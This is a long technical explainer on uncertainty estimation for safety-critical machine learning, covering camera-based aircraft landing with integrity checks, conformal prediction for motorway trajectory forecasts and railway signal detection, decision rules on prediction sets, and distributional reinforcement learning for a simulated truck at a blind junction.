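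The value of more training data depends on where the 2% comes from. If it is the well-established rate at this kind of junction, more records will not change the decision, so they are worth nothing. But suppose the model assigns equal probability to rates of 0% and 4%. Enough records would show which is correct. The car would go at 0%, with a loss of 0, and wait at 4%, with a loss of 1. The average loss would be 0.5, and the records would be worth 0.5 on each approach. This calculation measures the value of a new view and of new data on the same scale, without requiring anyone to decide whether uncertainty that a car could remove by moving two metres is inherent or epistemic.

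How much new data would reduce a model's uncertainty depends partly on how the data are collected, so the designer has to specify their source. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of the uncertainty as what would disappear with unlimited data from that source, and the irreducible part as what would remain. They advise against relying on this split in practice, because data are never unlimited, and prefer to estimate the benefit of a particular amount of data.

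Their proposal is difficult to apply, as they acknowledge, because a designer has to predict what the data will contain before collecting them, usually with the current model. The ensemble that predicts 10 minutes for the journey past the school would simulate further journeys of about 10 minutes, so the designer would expect to learn very little from collecting more data. Starting from the decision better defines what the designer needs to know, but a biased model will still give the wrong answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on evaluating models against outside data, and warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not enough to decide whether to trust it.

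Mutual information is often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, but in their comparison it was better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next. They suggest that it tracks how much the model's parameters will change after the next observation, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time.

### The case for keeping the split

The best argument for two separate numbers also starts from a decision. Paplhám and colleagues consider a system that may decline to predict, and whose designer wants to limit both its average error and its average regret while declining as few cases as possible. They prove that the best rule is to decline whenever

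(1 − λ) × inherent uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty

exceeds a threshold, with a weight λ between ½ and 1 that depends on the two limits. If only the average error matters, λ is ½ and the rule amounts to a threshold on total uncertainty, so the split is unnecessary. If only the regret matters, λ is 1 and the inherent part drops out. Anywhere in between, the designer needs both numbers.

In the earlier example of a car waiting to cross a main road, the forecasts had a total variance of 4.0 on both roads, with 3.6 inherent and 0.4 epistemic on the familiar road and the reverse on the unfamiliar one. A threshold on total uncertainty therefore treats them the same. With λ at 0.8, the familiar road scores 1.04 and the unfamiliar one 2.96, so the system will decline the unfamiliar road first. This makes sense if declining means asking a person, because someone with perfect knowledge of the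 road could remove 3.6 of the variance on the unfamiliar road but only 0.4 on the familiar one.

Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful during training, particularly for choosing which data to collect. They ask researchers to state exactly what they mean by the terms and what decision the estimates should support.

The theorem applies to the true values, but a designer has only estimates. For the taxi journey past the school, the ensemble's epistemic estimate was 0.02 when the avoidable squared error was 16. With λ at 1, the system would make its own prediction there and ask about other streets instead, even though a local driver could have corrected the prediction by four minutes. Comparing predicted and actual times on held-out journeys, street by street and hour by hour, would make the error obvious. Jiménez and colleagues recommend a separate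 check of this kind for any safety-critical use.

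## Landing an aircraft by camera

When a neural network locates a runway in images from a landing aircraft's camera, its predictions can be checked against the runway's known shape, a check that isn't available for a taxi forecast. Aeronautical databases list the coordinates of runway corners. If the network finds the four corners in an image, a program can use them to calculate the camera's position. The program can also detect when no camera position would put the corners where the network placed them.

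Aircraft have landed automatically for decades, mostly by following radio beams from the instrument landing system on the ground. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons for adding a camera. Aircraft and vehicles near the runway can disturb the beams, so controllers may have to keep areas clear, which reduces the number of landings. Satellite guidance avoids some of these problems but is vulnerable to jamming and false signals. A camera depends on neither system, but it needs a view of the runway.

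### From an image to a position

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) divide the task into two stages. A network estimates where the corners are in the image, and a solver then finds the aircraft's position and orientation.

The network receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels that contains the whole runway. A standard image network reduces the crop to a coarse grid, and a small extra layer gives every cell a score for each runway corner. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total turns them into probabilities. The predicted corner is the average of the cell positions weighted by these probabilities, an operation called a soft argmax. If a cell at pixel 96 has a probability of 0.75 and its neighbour at pixel 128 has 0.25, the prediction is pixel 104. Because the average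 can fall anywhere between cells, a coarse grid can still give a position to within a fraction of a pixel.

Another layer outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner, so the network describes each coordinate by a normal distribution. Training uses the same loss as the arrival-time network described earlier, (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ², summed over the coordinates. The paper's formula lacks the ½ before the logarithm. A network trained on the formula as printed would learn variances half the correct size, and so standard deviations about 29% too small. The researchers measured a smaller shortfall, so the omission is probably a misprint.

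The solver searches for the position and orientation that would put the known runway corners closest to the predicted ones. It divides each squared distance by the corner's stated variance, so a corner with a standard deviation of 3 pixels counts one-ninth as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

Valentin and colleagues used the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. As a baseline, they gave each of three image networks a conventional output layer, which discards the spatial layout of the grid. The table shows the mean errors in pixels.

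| Image network | Conventional output layer | Soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models processed between 30 and 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. Their errors would probably be larger in service than in these tests. The researchers used the annotated corners to choose each crop, so the results exclude any mistakes a runway detector would make. They also split the images at random, so the validation set may include runways that also appear in the training set. They call for further studies with real-world images.

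### Calibration and sharpness

The remaining tests used the ResNet18 version with soft argmax. Its predicted probabilities were close to the observed frequencies, but it was slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues estimate that increasing every standard deviation by about 20% would calibrate it fully on the validation images.

They also measured sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. The earlier model that gave a 2% risk for every hidden side road was calibrated but not sharp. Suppose that a network's corner errors have a standard deviation of 1 pixel in clear air and 7 pixels in haze, and that half of all approaches are hazy. A network that always predicts a standard deviation of 5 pixels has the right variance overall, since the average of 1 and 49 is 25. A network that predicts 1 pixel in clear air and 7 in haze also has the right overall variance, but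 its average standard deviation is only 4 pixels. It is more useful because the solver can rely on the clear images and discount the hazy ones. In the tests, the typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel, in line with the measured errors.

Because these standard deviations come from a single network, they mix noise (here including blur and inconsistent annotation) with the network's own errors, as the fitted variances in the taxi example do. They therefore do not measure epistemic uncertainty separately. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may make severe errors with high confidence on images unlike its training data, so they do not rely on its uncertainty estimates alone to reject a position fix.

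### A check borrowed from satellite navigation

Satellite receivers use a safeguard called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error, and with more than four it can test whether the measured distances agree. Valentin and colleagues adapted this test to runway corners. Four corners supply eight measurements, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation. The check needs the extra measurements because with only six, the solver could normally find a perfect fit whatever the network predicted.

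After finding the best fit, the program projects the known corners back into the image. The residuals, rₓ and r_y, are the horizontal and vertical differences between these points and the network's predictions. The program divides each residual by its stated standard deviation and adds up the squares:

T = Σ [(rₓ / σₓ)² + (r_y / σ_y)²]

where the sum runs over the corners. If the errors are independent and follow the stated normal distributions, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each surplus measurement. The chance that T exceeds a threshold c is then e^(−c/2). A designer willing to reject one good fix in 1,000 would set c to −2 ln 0.001, or 13.8, and the system would reject any fix with a larger T. At 30 fixes a second, that is one false alarm about every 33 seconds, which costs little if the system can use the next image.

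The paper's algorithm listing compares a probability density with the threshold, but the method needs a cumulative probability. The density is highest for the best fits, so an engineer who implemented the listing as written could reject them.

Suppose an aircraft is 150 metres up on the extended centreline, 3,000 metres from a runway that is 3,000 metres long and 60 metres wide. In its camera image, an object 1 metre wide at a distance of 2,400 metres is one pixel wide, so the near end of the runway should be 48 pixels wide and the far end 24. The network places each far corner too far from the centreline, by 0.85 pixels in an ordinary image and 4.25 pixels in a faulty one. The solver moves the estimated position slightly to reduce the mismatch, which leaves some of the error at each end. With a stated standard deviation of 1 pixel everywhere, the results are approximately as follows.

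| Corner | Residual, ordinary image | Contribution to T | Residual, faulty image | Contribution to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near left | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Near right | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Far left | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Far right | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Total | | 1.36 | | 34 |

The system accepts the first fix and rejects the second. In the faulty image, the far end of the runway is 32.5 pixels wide, which would put it about 4,430 metres away. Judging by its width, the near end is 3,000 metres away. The runway is 3,000 metres long, so the two distances cannot both be right.

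The check depends on accurate standard deviations. If the network had output 2 pixels for the two far corners, T would have been about 9 and the faulty fix would have passed. Valentin and colleagues explain that overstated uncertainty makes the test less sensitive, yet they also write that slight underconfidence is preferable because it keeps the test sensitive. The first statement is correct. Overstating the uncertainty is safer when combining the fix with other sensors, because an overconfident fix would receive too much weight. The same standard deviations are used for both purposes, so a designer cannot simply enlarge them to be safe.

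### Faults that pass the check

The researchers tested the check on a failure they had seen, in which the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. They recreated this error for every validation image. The T values for these errors were clearly separate from those for normal predictions, which closely followed the theoretical distribution.

That separation may not hold at every distance. In the example above, placing the far end 184 metres too close would move its corners about 1.9 pixels down the image and 0.4 pixels outward. T would be about 0.3, so the fix would pass with a height almost 5 metres too low. The solver gets the distance mainly from the widths of the two ends, and the height from the vertical gap between them. An error that changes only the gap has the same effect on the image as a change in height and camera angle. If the network placed both far corners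 4 pixels too low and made no other error, the gap would shrink from 60 pixels to 56, the estimated height would be 140 metres instead of 150, and the residuals would be close to zero.

Sideways errors can pass in the same way. If the network shifts the near corners 8 pixels to the right and the far corners 4 pixels to the right, its prediction matches the view from an aircraft 10 metres further left. If the network picks the wrong one of two parallel runways with the same dimensions, its four corners would also be consistent, and the position fix would be wrong by the distance between the runways.

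Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes less effective as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. This weakness is especially serious for epistemic uncertainty. Random noise affects each corner separately, but a network that errs on an unfamiliar runway may well misplace several corners for the same reason. Another instrument can catch some of these errors. For instance, a radio altimeter could show that the estimated height was 10 metres too low.

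### Adding uncertainty to an existing detector

A manufacturer with a tested corner detector may not want to retrain it to output uncertainty, because any change to its predictions could require new validation or certification. Klushyn and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, leave the detector unchanged and train additional layers to predict the spread of its errors. The detector belongs to the YOLO-Pose family, which locates objects and specific points on them in a single pass. The new layers also predict how a point's horizontal and vertical errors vary together, so the likely region around a corner can be a tilted ellipse.

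During training, each example has a weight of

w = c^α / s²

where c is the detector's confidence in the object, s² is the object's area in the image, and α controls how much the confidence matters. The first factor favours predictions that the detector is likely to keep in use. The second stops large objects from dominating the training, which matters because a runway appears small at the start of an approach and grows as the aircraft descends. After training, the researchers rescale the spreads on held-out images.

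The researchers first tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using the labelled joints of the people in them. With normal distributions, the larger of two YOLO-NAS-Pose models had an average gap of 6.0 percentage points between stated and observed coverage. Student-t distributions, which allow for more frequent extreme errors, reduced the gap to 0.2 points. Without the two weighting factors, the gap for normal distributions was 8.0 points.

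The method can also remove points whose predicted variance is too large for the size of the object. The researchers used held-out data to choose the threshold that best separated well-placed points from badly placed ones. On COCO, this filter kept 83% to 84% of the points. Calibration improved most for knees and ankles, because the detector often confused left and right legs. The overall effect on calibration was mixed, and the coverage gap grew slightly with Student-t distributions.

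The landing experiments used more than a million images from aircraft cameras, taken at several airports by day and night, from about 6,000 metres out until touchdown. They used only normal distributions because the navigation software requires them. Normal distributions fitted the errors for runway corners much better than those for human joints, presumably because runways vary less than people and their corners are hidden less often. Calibration was similar for small and large runway images, and removing uncertain corners improved it further.

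The solver weights each remaining corner according to its predicted spread, then converts the spreads into an uncertainty for the aircraft's position. This position uncertainty was less well calibrated than the spreads in the image. The conversion treats the geometry as locally linear, which is a poor approximation when the runway is far away, and assumes the camera's calibration is exact.

Removing a corner also affects the integrity check. Three corners supply six measurements, all of which are needed to determine the six unknowns, so none are left for the check. Klushyn and colleagues describe an alternative in which the aircraft's inertial sensors supply its orientation, so the solver has only three unknowns. Three corners then leave three surplus measurements, and even two corners leave one.

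The researchers do not try to separate inherent from epistemic uncertainty, which mattered during a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport. The detector's training data had not prepared it for such fog. It failed in several frames, and the predicted spreads did not consistently increase.

This is dangerous because the position goes into a Kalman filter, a program that combines measurements from several sensors, giving more weight to those with lower stated uncertainty. The filter treats errors in successive images as independent. Thirty independent position estimates, each with a standard deviation of 6 metres, have an average with a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres. But if fog causes the same 6-metre error in all thirty, averaging does not reduce the error, even though the filter's stated uncertainty still shrinks. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that safe use requires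 another safeguard, such as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a monitor for unfamiliar images or an integrity check on the position.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Existing certification methods do not fit neural networks well. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace code back to written requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that they cannot do this for a network, whose behaviour depends on its training and weights. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is developing ED-324, a standard for machine learning, with a target date of December 2026.

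The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work, but no calibration test or rejection threshold that an applicant's network must meet. A 2021 FAA technical report on neural-network landing guidance for small aircraft was research and imposed no requirements.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) reports that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes quantifying the uncertainty of predictions a critical requirement, under item EXP-07. Valentin and colleagues cite EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning when they argue for monitoring a system's safety while it operates.

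In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to EASA's summary, the specifications should maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which covers automated operations with no person present. Neither the summary of the notice nor the announcement of the third issue (EASA, 2026) mentions uncertainty estimates or runtime monitoring.

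In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that a regulator could ask an applicant whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and rare cases, and how the operator detects declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The paper does not mention uncertainty estimates or their calibration, and it does not specify how quickly monitoring must work. An operator might answer the question about changes in the data with a monthly comparison of images. This could reveal that fog had become more common, but it would not stop an aircraft from using a bad position fix during its approach.

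## Predicting the paths of vehicles on a motorway

An automated car on a motorway has to predict where the vehicles around it will be several seconds from now, and it cannot look up the answer in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) estimates both inherent and epistemic uncertainty for such predictions, then corrects the result with conformal prediction. The model receives three seconds of movement by a vehicle and its neighbours, without a map, and predicts the vehicle's path over the next five seconds.

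### From acceleration to position

The researchers started from X-TRACK, an existing network that predicts a vehicle's acceleration along its direction of travel and its yaw rate (how fast it is turning). A kinematic bicycle model then converts these step by step into speeds, headings and positions, using equations that treat the vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel. This keeps the predicted path consistent with how vehicles move. For predictions five seconds ahead, X-TRACK had a root-mean-square error of 2.16 metres, compared with 3.17 metres for a version that predicted positions directly.

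A small error in predicted acceleration becomes a large error in position. If the prediction is wrong by a constant 0.4 m/s², the position is wrong by ½ × 0.4 × t², which is 0.2 metres after one second and 5 metres after five. The room a planner should leave depends on the uncertainty in position, so the uncertainty in acceleration has to be propagated through the motion model along with the prediction.

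In the ensemble version, each of five networks outputs a mean and a variance for the acceleration and the yaw rate at every future step. The program draws 16 random sequences from each network's distributions and runs them through the motion model, which gives 80 possible paths. At any given moment, a covariance matrix for each network describes how widely its 16 positions spread along and across the road, and how the two directions vary together. As in the variance split for arrival times, the average of the five matrices estimates the inherent uncertainty, the covariance of the five networks' mean positions estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the total is their sum.

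Suppose that, for a prediction five seconds ahead, the inherent variance is 3.0 m² along the road and 0.20 m² across it, and the epistemic variance is 1.0 m² and 0.05 m² respectively. The total variances are then 4.0 m² and 0.25 m², so the standard deviations are 2 metres and 0.5 metres. Chugh and Dorn also built a version with Monte Carlo dropout, whose 20 runs produce 320 paths.

The program draws the acceleration at each step independently, but a driver who brakes harder than expected usually keeps braking for a while. With ten steps a second and a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s², independent errors largely cancel out, and the position after five seconds has a standard deviation of only 0.8 metres. If the same error lasted throughout, the standard deviation would be 5 metres. The networks can compensate by learning larger variances, because their training loss also scores the resulting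 positions, but those variances would then no longer describe the acceleration.

### Turning past errors into a region

This calculation does not ensure that a region meant to contain the vehicle 95% of the time will do so. Conformal prediction adds that assurance by measuring the model's errors on data it was not trained on.

In the simplest version, an engineer sets aside 99 recorded scenes, predicts where a vehicle will be after five seconds in each, and measures the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The engineer sorts these 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 3.2 metres, the system draws a circle of that radius around every new prediction.

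The new prediction will have an error as well, which makes 100 in total. The guarantee requires the calibration scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities would be the same in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The vehicle is inside the circle if its error takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90%. In general, with n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the error in place

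k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and the new error falls within it with probability k / (n + 1), as *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (2026) also states.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or its errors are not normally distributed, though a poor model needs a larger circle. The number of calibration scenes limits how high the guarantee can be. With 99 errors, the engineer can guarantee 99% by using the largest one, but a guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 errors.

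A single radius is wasteful because it gives a lorry at a steady speed as much room as a car weaving through traffic. Chugh and Dorn therefore divided each error by its predicted spread, using the Mahalanobis distance. If the standard deviations are 2 metres along the road and half a metre across it, with no correlation, an error of 1 metre has a score of 0.5 along the road and 2 across it. They had 685 calibration scenes and a target of 95%, so their cut-off was the 652nd smallest score. Each region is an ellipse with the predicted proportions, scaled by the cut-off. They repeated the ranking for every future time step because errors grow with time.

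### Results on German motorways

The scenes came from highD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The researchers used 9,604 scenes for training, 686 for validation, 685 for calibration and 2,747 for testing.

| | X-TRACK | With dropout | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over five seconds (metres) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Error after five seconds (metres) | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.49 |
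| Coverage of 95% regions before calibration | – | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Coverage after calibration | – | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Average region width before calibration (metres) | – | 2.24 | 1.57 |
| Average region width after calibration (metres) | – | 2.61 | 2.11 |

GFTNNv2, the best of the six other models compared, had an average error of 0.92 metres and a final error of 2.20 metres. The ensemble was more accurate than all six and reached the target coverage with smaller regions than dropout did. Its total uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.33 with its error, so a large region was a weak sign that a particular prediction would be poor.

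The paper is inconsistent about the uncalibrated regions. Its table shows that the 95% regions contained the vehicle less than 70% of the time, but the text describes coverage as above the ideal at most levels and close to it near 95%. If the table is right, the separate cut-offs could explain why the ensemble's regions needed to become only a third wider on average. Regions for the first second are tiny, so making them several times larger would add little to an average across five seconds.

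The widths are averaged over both directions and all time steps, so they don't show how long the regions become in the last steps. They also describe the position of a single point, so a planner has to add the vehicle's length and width.

In one experiment, Chugh and Dorn isolated epistemic uncertainty by training ensembles without variance outputs, so that the only spread came from disagreement among the networks. The uncalibrated 95% regions contained the vehicle 25.2% of the time with five identical designs and 42.4% of the time with five slightly different ones. Some of the networks in the second group were also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for the increase. In both cases, disagreement alone left out most of the error. Chugh and Dorn don't report a matching test for inherent uncertainty alone, or a test of whether epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar roads.

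### What an average guarantee leaves out

The 90% in the example is an average over possible new scenes and possible sets of 99 calibration scenes, but an engineer has only one such set. If that set contains unusually easy scenes, the circle will be too small for as long as the system uses it. If scenes are independent, the true coverage varies between sets of 99 with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a particular circle might well cover 87% or 93%.

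Rare manoeuvres are a more serious problem, because a correct average can hide errors in predicting them, as it can at unfamiliar junctions. If 40 of 1,000 vehicles cut in front of the automated car, a region that contains 890 of the other 960 but only 10 of the 40 still has 90% coverage.

Nine recordings of vehicles cutting in are enough to calibrate a separate 90% cut-off for them, but it would be very unstable because it would be the largest of the nine errors. The system also could not tell when to apply it, because whether a vehicle will cut in is what it is trying to predict. It can only group vehicles by something it already observes, such as a flashing indicator or a drift towards the lane marking, so drivers who give no sign remain in the large group. Finer groups cannot solve the problem completely either. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction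 Sets*, note that a guarantee for every individual input is generally impossible when inputs vary continuously, as speeds and distances do.

The coverage guarantee also applies to each time step separately. If a planner checks a vehicle's position at five moments, with 95% coverage at each, the chance that all five regions contain the vehicle could be as low as 75%. The chance will usually be higher, because a path that is well predicted at four seconds is probably well predicted at five.

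The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. Suppose 60 of the 99 calibration errors were below 1.6 metres. If every error doubles on a wet road, the 3.2-metre circle will contain the vehicle only about 60% of the time, but the system will still label it 90%. The highD results could not reveal this because the calibration and test scenes came from the same set of recordings. The recordings also show human drivers responding to each other. Drivers might respond differently to an automated car that leaves long gaps, and the calibration errors would then be out of date.

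Malinin and colleagues (2021) built the *Shifts* dataset to test predictions under conditions that differ from those in training. Its vehicle-motion task provides training scenes from Moscow in dry weather and test scenes from other cities, some with rain or snow. A model scores well if its errors are small and its uncertainty is highest where its errors are largest. A 2022 extension added tasks on medical scans and the power consumption of ships, but none on driving.

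*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions variants of conformal prediction that aim to keep their guarantees under distribution shift. A simpler remedy is to collect calibration errors again in the new conditions. The model does not need retraining, because only the calibration scenes and the scenes in use have to be exchangeable. However, the new cut-off is available only after someone has noticed the change and recorded what the vehicles did.

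Conformal prediction does not identify the kind of uncertainty either. It scales the sum of the two covariances by a single factor, so a car in erratic but familiar traffic and a slow convoy unlike anything in the training data will receive the same prediction region if their total covariances are equal.

### Margins around railway signals

Conformal prediction can also enlarge the boxes that a detector draws around objects. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) applied it to light signals on French railways. High-speed lines can show signals inside the cab, but this is too expensive for the whole network. On other lines, automatic recognition could reduce the strain on drivers. The study used 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and an existing detector, which was not retrained.

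On calibration images, they measured how far each side of a detected box would have to move outwards to cover the true box. They ranked these distances for each side, chose a cut-off, and added it to detected boxes as a margin. A miss on any of the four sides counts as a failure, so they allowed each side a miss rate of 2.5%, a quarter of the 10% total.

The margins were 22% of the box's width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of its height at the top and 21% at the bottom. A box 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high grows to about 29 by 79, which is 2.26 times the original area. This change raised the share of detected signals completely inside their boxes from 10.6% to 89.4%. Margins in fixed numbers of pixels gave 92.1%. The initial figure is low because a box that cuts off even a single row of pixels counts as a miss.

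This guarantee covers only the signals that the detector finds. In a second study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) used 3,414 images from 41 lines and also tried to guarantee results for whole images, where a missed signal counts as an error. A margin can't help when an image has no detections, because there is no box to enlarge. In their original form, two of the three detectors missed so many signals that no margin could reach the 90% target.

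| Detector | Growth for detected signals only | Growth when three-quarters of all signals in an image must be covered |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, original | 1.35 | Target unreachable |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on railway images | 1.33 | 25.96 |
| DiffusionDet, original | 1.53 | 9.83 |

The growth figures appear to be for side length, since the formula takes the square root of the ratio of areas. YOLOv5m seemed the best detector in the first test because it found few signals and located those accurately. In the second test, each side of its boxes had to become about 26 times as long, so the boxes would cover most of the image. A small margin is therefore reassuring only if the detector also misses few signals.

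Andéol and colleagues also combined the four sides in a less wasteful way, by ranking the largest of the four errors in each box. One cut-off then applied to all sides, so they no longer had to divide the miss rate by four. With margins in pixels, this reduced the growth of DiffusionDet's boxes from 1.88 to 1.53, while coverage fell from 96% to 92%, closer to the target. A motorway planner could do the same with time steps by ranking the largest score along each recorded path. The resulting regions would contain the whole path at the chosen rate.

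The margins also shrink if the system does not need to cover every pixel. When the target was to cover 90% of the signals' area on average, DiffusionDet's growth was 1.56, even with missed signals included. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) developed this into a three-step method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. The first step sets the minimum confidence for keeping a detection, so that the system retains enough boxes. The other two set the margins and the list of possible classes for each box. They tested the method on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, with permitted error rates of 5% for location and 5% for class. Their measure of box size was 1.58 when the boxes had to cover whole objects and 1.06 when they had to cover a share of the area. A drawback of the first step is that it can retain many boxes. To keep at least as many boxes as there were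 objects, the strict version retained about 26 per image.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) enlarged the detector's boxes in road scenes by margins proportional to its estimate of inherent uncertainty. Compared with fixed margins, this raised the overlap between enlarged and true boxes from 75% to 80% on KITTI, a driving dataset, but lowered coverage from 75% to 72%. They allowed a 10% miss rate for each of the four sides, so the guaranteed coverage for a whole box was only 60%.

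Ries and colleagues also took a detector trained on one driving dataset, BDD, and used it on another, CODA. Scaled margins improved the overlap from 45% to 51%, with coverage of about 70%. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but they also calibrated the margins on CODA images. The shift was therefore between training and use, and the guarantee still holds under that kind of shift. It would not hold for a car that entered the new conditions with margins calibrated on BDD, a case they did not test.

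### Acting on a set of possible outcomes

A planner still has to choose what to do with a region or a list of possibilities. One approach is to treat everything in the set as possible and everything outside it as impossible, then choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Wang and Dobriban show why this can be a mistake. The truth lies outside the set with a probability of up to α, and the loss there may be enormous. If the set's guarantee holds in the present situation, the largest expected loss of an action is

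worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. The largest value occurs when the truth is the worst outcome outside the set with probability α and the worst one inside it the rest of the time. The best action is the one that makes this sum smallest.

The toy driving experiment describes each scene by whether something is close ahead, on the left and on the right, which gives eight possible states. The car can keep going, move left, move right or stop. A collision has a penalty of 60. Moving sideways has a penalty of 3, plus 2 if the road ahead was clear. Stopping has a penalty of 6 if the road was clear and 2 if it was blocked.

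Suppose the car's prediction set contains two states, one with everything clear and one with an obstacle ahead but both sides clear. With α at 5%, these costs give the following results.

| Action | Worst loss inside the set | Worst loss outside | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Move left | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Move right | 5 | 65 | 8 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A planner that considers only what is in the set will move left or right, because 5 is less than 6. Under the full rule it will stop, because a vehicle might be beside it even though the set excludes that. The two rules lead to different actions in this example whenever α is above about 1.7%.

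In the experiment, Wang and Dobriban used an existing detector on images from BDD100K and converted its scores into probabilities for the eight states. They applied both rules to the same prediction sets. At miss rates of 3% and above, the full rule had lower average losses than the rule that uses only the states in the set. Their complete method, which also accounts for the losses when constructing the sets, made fewer of the mistakes that lead to a collision.

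The experiment used single photographs and estimated distance from the size and position of boxes in the image. Nothing moved in response to the car, and no state included a vehicle behind it. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane can cause a collision, so the loss of 6 for stopping would be far too low. A designer would have to add gentler actions, such as easing off to open a gap, and assign each a loss.

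The rule also needs the miss rate in the current situation, but conformal prediction gives only an average. If the set contains only the all-clear state, keeping going scores 60α, or 3 at a miss rate of 5%, and stopping scores 6, so the car keeps going. If sets miss the truth 20% of the time in scenes like this one, keeping going should score 12 and the car should stop. A designer might raise α when the epistemic estimate is high, but Wang and Dobriban did not test this, and the conformal guarantee would not determine how large the increase should be.

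## A simulated truck at a blind intersection

The planner in Wang and Dobriban's experiment chose one action for one photograph, using losses they had set in advance. A vehicle approaching a junction has to choose again every second, and each choice limits the later ones. For example, a truck that keeps its speed for two more seconds may no longer be able to stop. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) trained a simulated truck to make such choices by trial and error and to estimate the inherent and epistemic uncertainty of each one. Researchers were still building on their design in 2026.

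### The junction and the rewards

The truck is 12 metres long and starts 200 metres south of a crossing where it must give way. Its target speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h). Cars arrive from the east and west with target speeds of 10 to 15 m/s and either go straight on or turn right. The truck receives the exact position, speed and heading of every car within 200 metres, except those behind large objects near the junction. These data do not show whether a hidden car is coming or whether a visible one is about to turn.

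Every second, the truck chooses one of three actions. "Go" accelerates towards 15 m/s, "cruise" keeps the current speed, and "stop" brings the truck to a halt at the stop line, or brakes as hard as possible if the truck has already passed the line. The truck can brake at up to 3 m/s², so stopping from 15 m/s takes at least 15² / (2 × 3), or 37.5 metres. A run ends when the truck has crossed the intersection or collided, or after 100 seconds.

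The truck earns a reward of 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision. It also gets −10 for a near miss, which means coming within 2.5 metres of a car lengthwise or 1 metre sideways. Everything else earns zero. Future rewards lose 5% of their value for each second of delay, which is the only incentive to cross sooner. A crossing 10 seconds away is therefore worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6.0, and one 20 seconds away is worth about 3.6. The sum of the discounted rewards is called the return.

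### Learning a distribution of returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and adjusting its estimates to fit the rewards that follow. A common method, the deep Q-network, estimates only the average return of each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the range of possible returns and their probabilities. Suppose that "go" has a 90% chance of a return of 8 and a 10% chance of a return of −10. The deep Q-network estimates the average, 6.2, while the distributional method also estimates the 10% chance of −10. Hoel and colleagues use the spread of this distribution to estimate inherent uncertainty.

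Their network represents the distribution by its quantiles. It takes the traffic situation and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and for each action it outputs the return Z_τ that a share τ of outcomes should fall below. During training, the program compares this output with a target:

target = reward just received + 0.95 × Z_τ′ for the best action in the next situation

where τ′ is another randomly chosen fraction. The loss gives an error the weight τ if the target is above the estimate and 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.1, an estimate that is too high therefore costs nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the estimate down until only about a tenth of outcomes fall below it.

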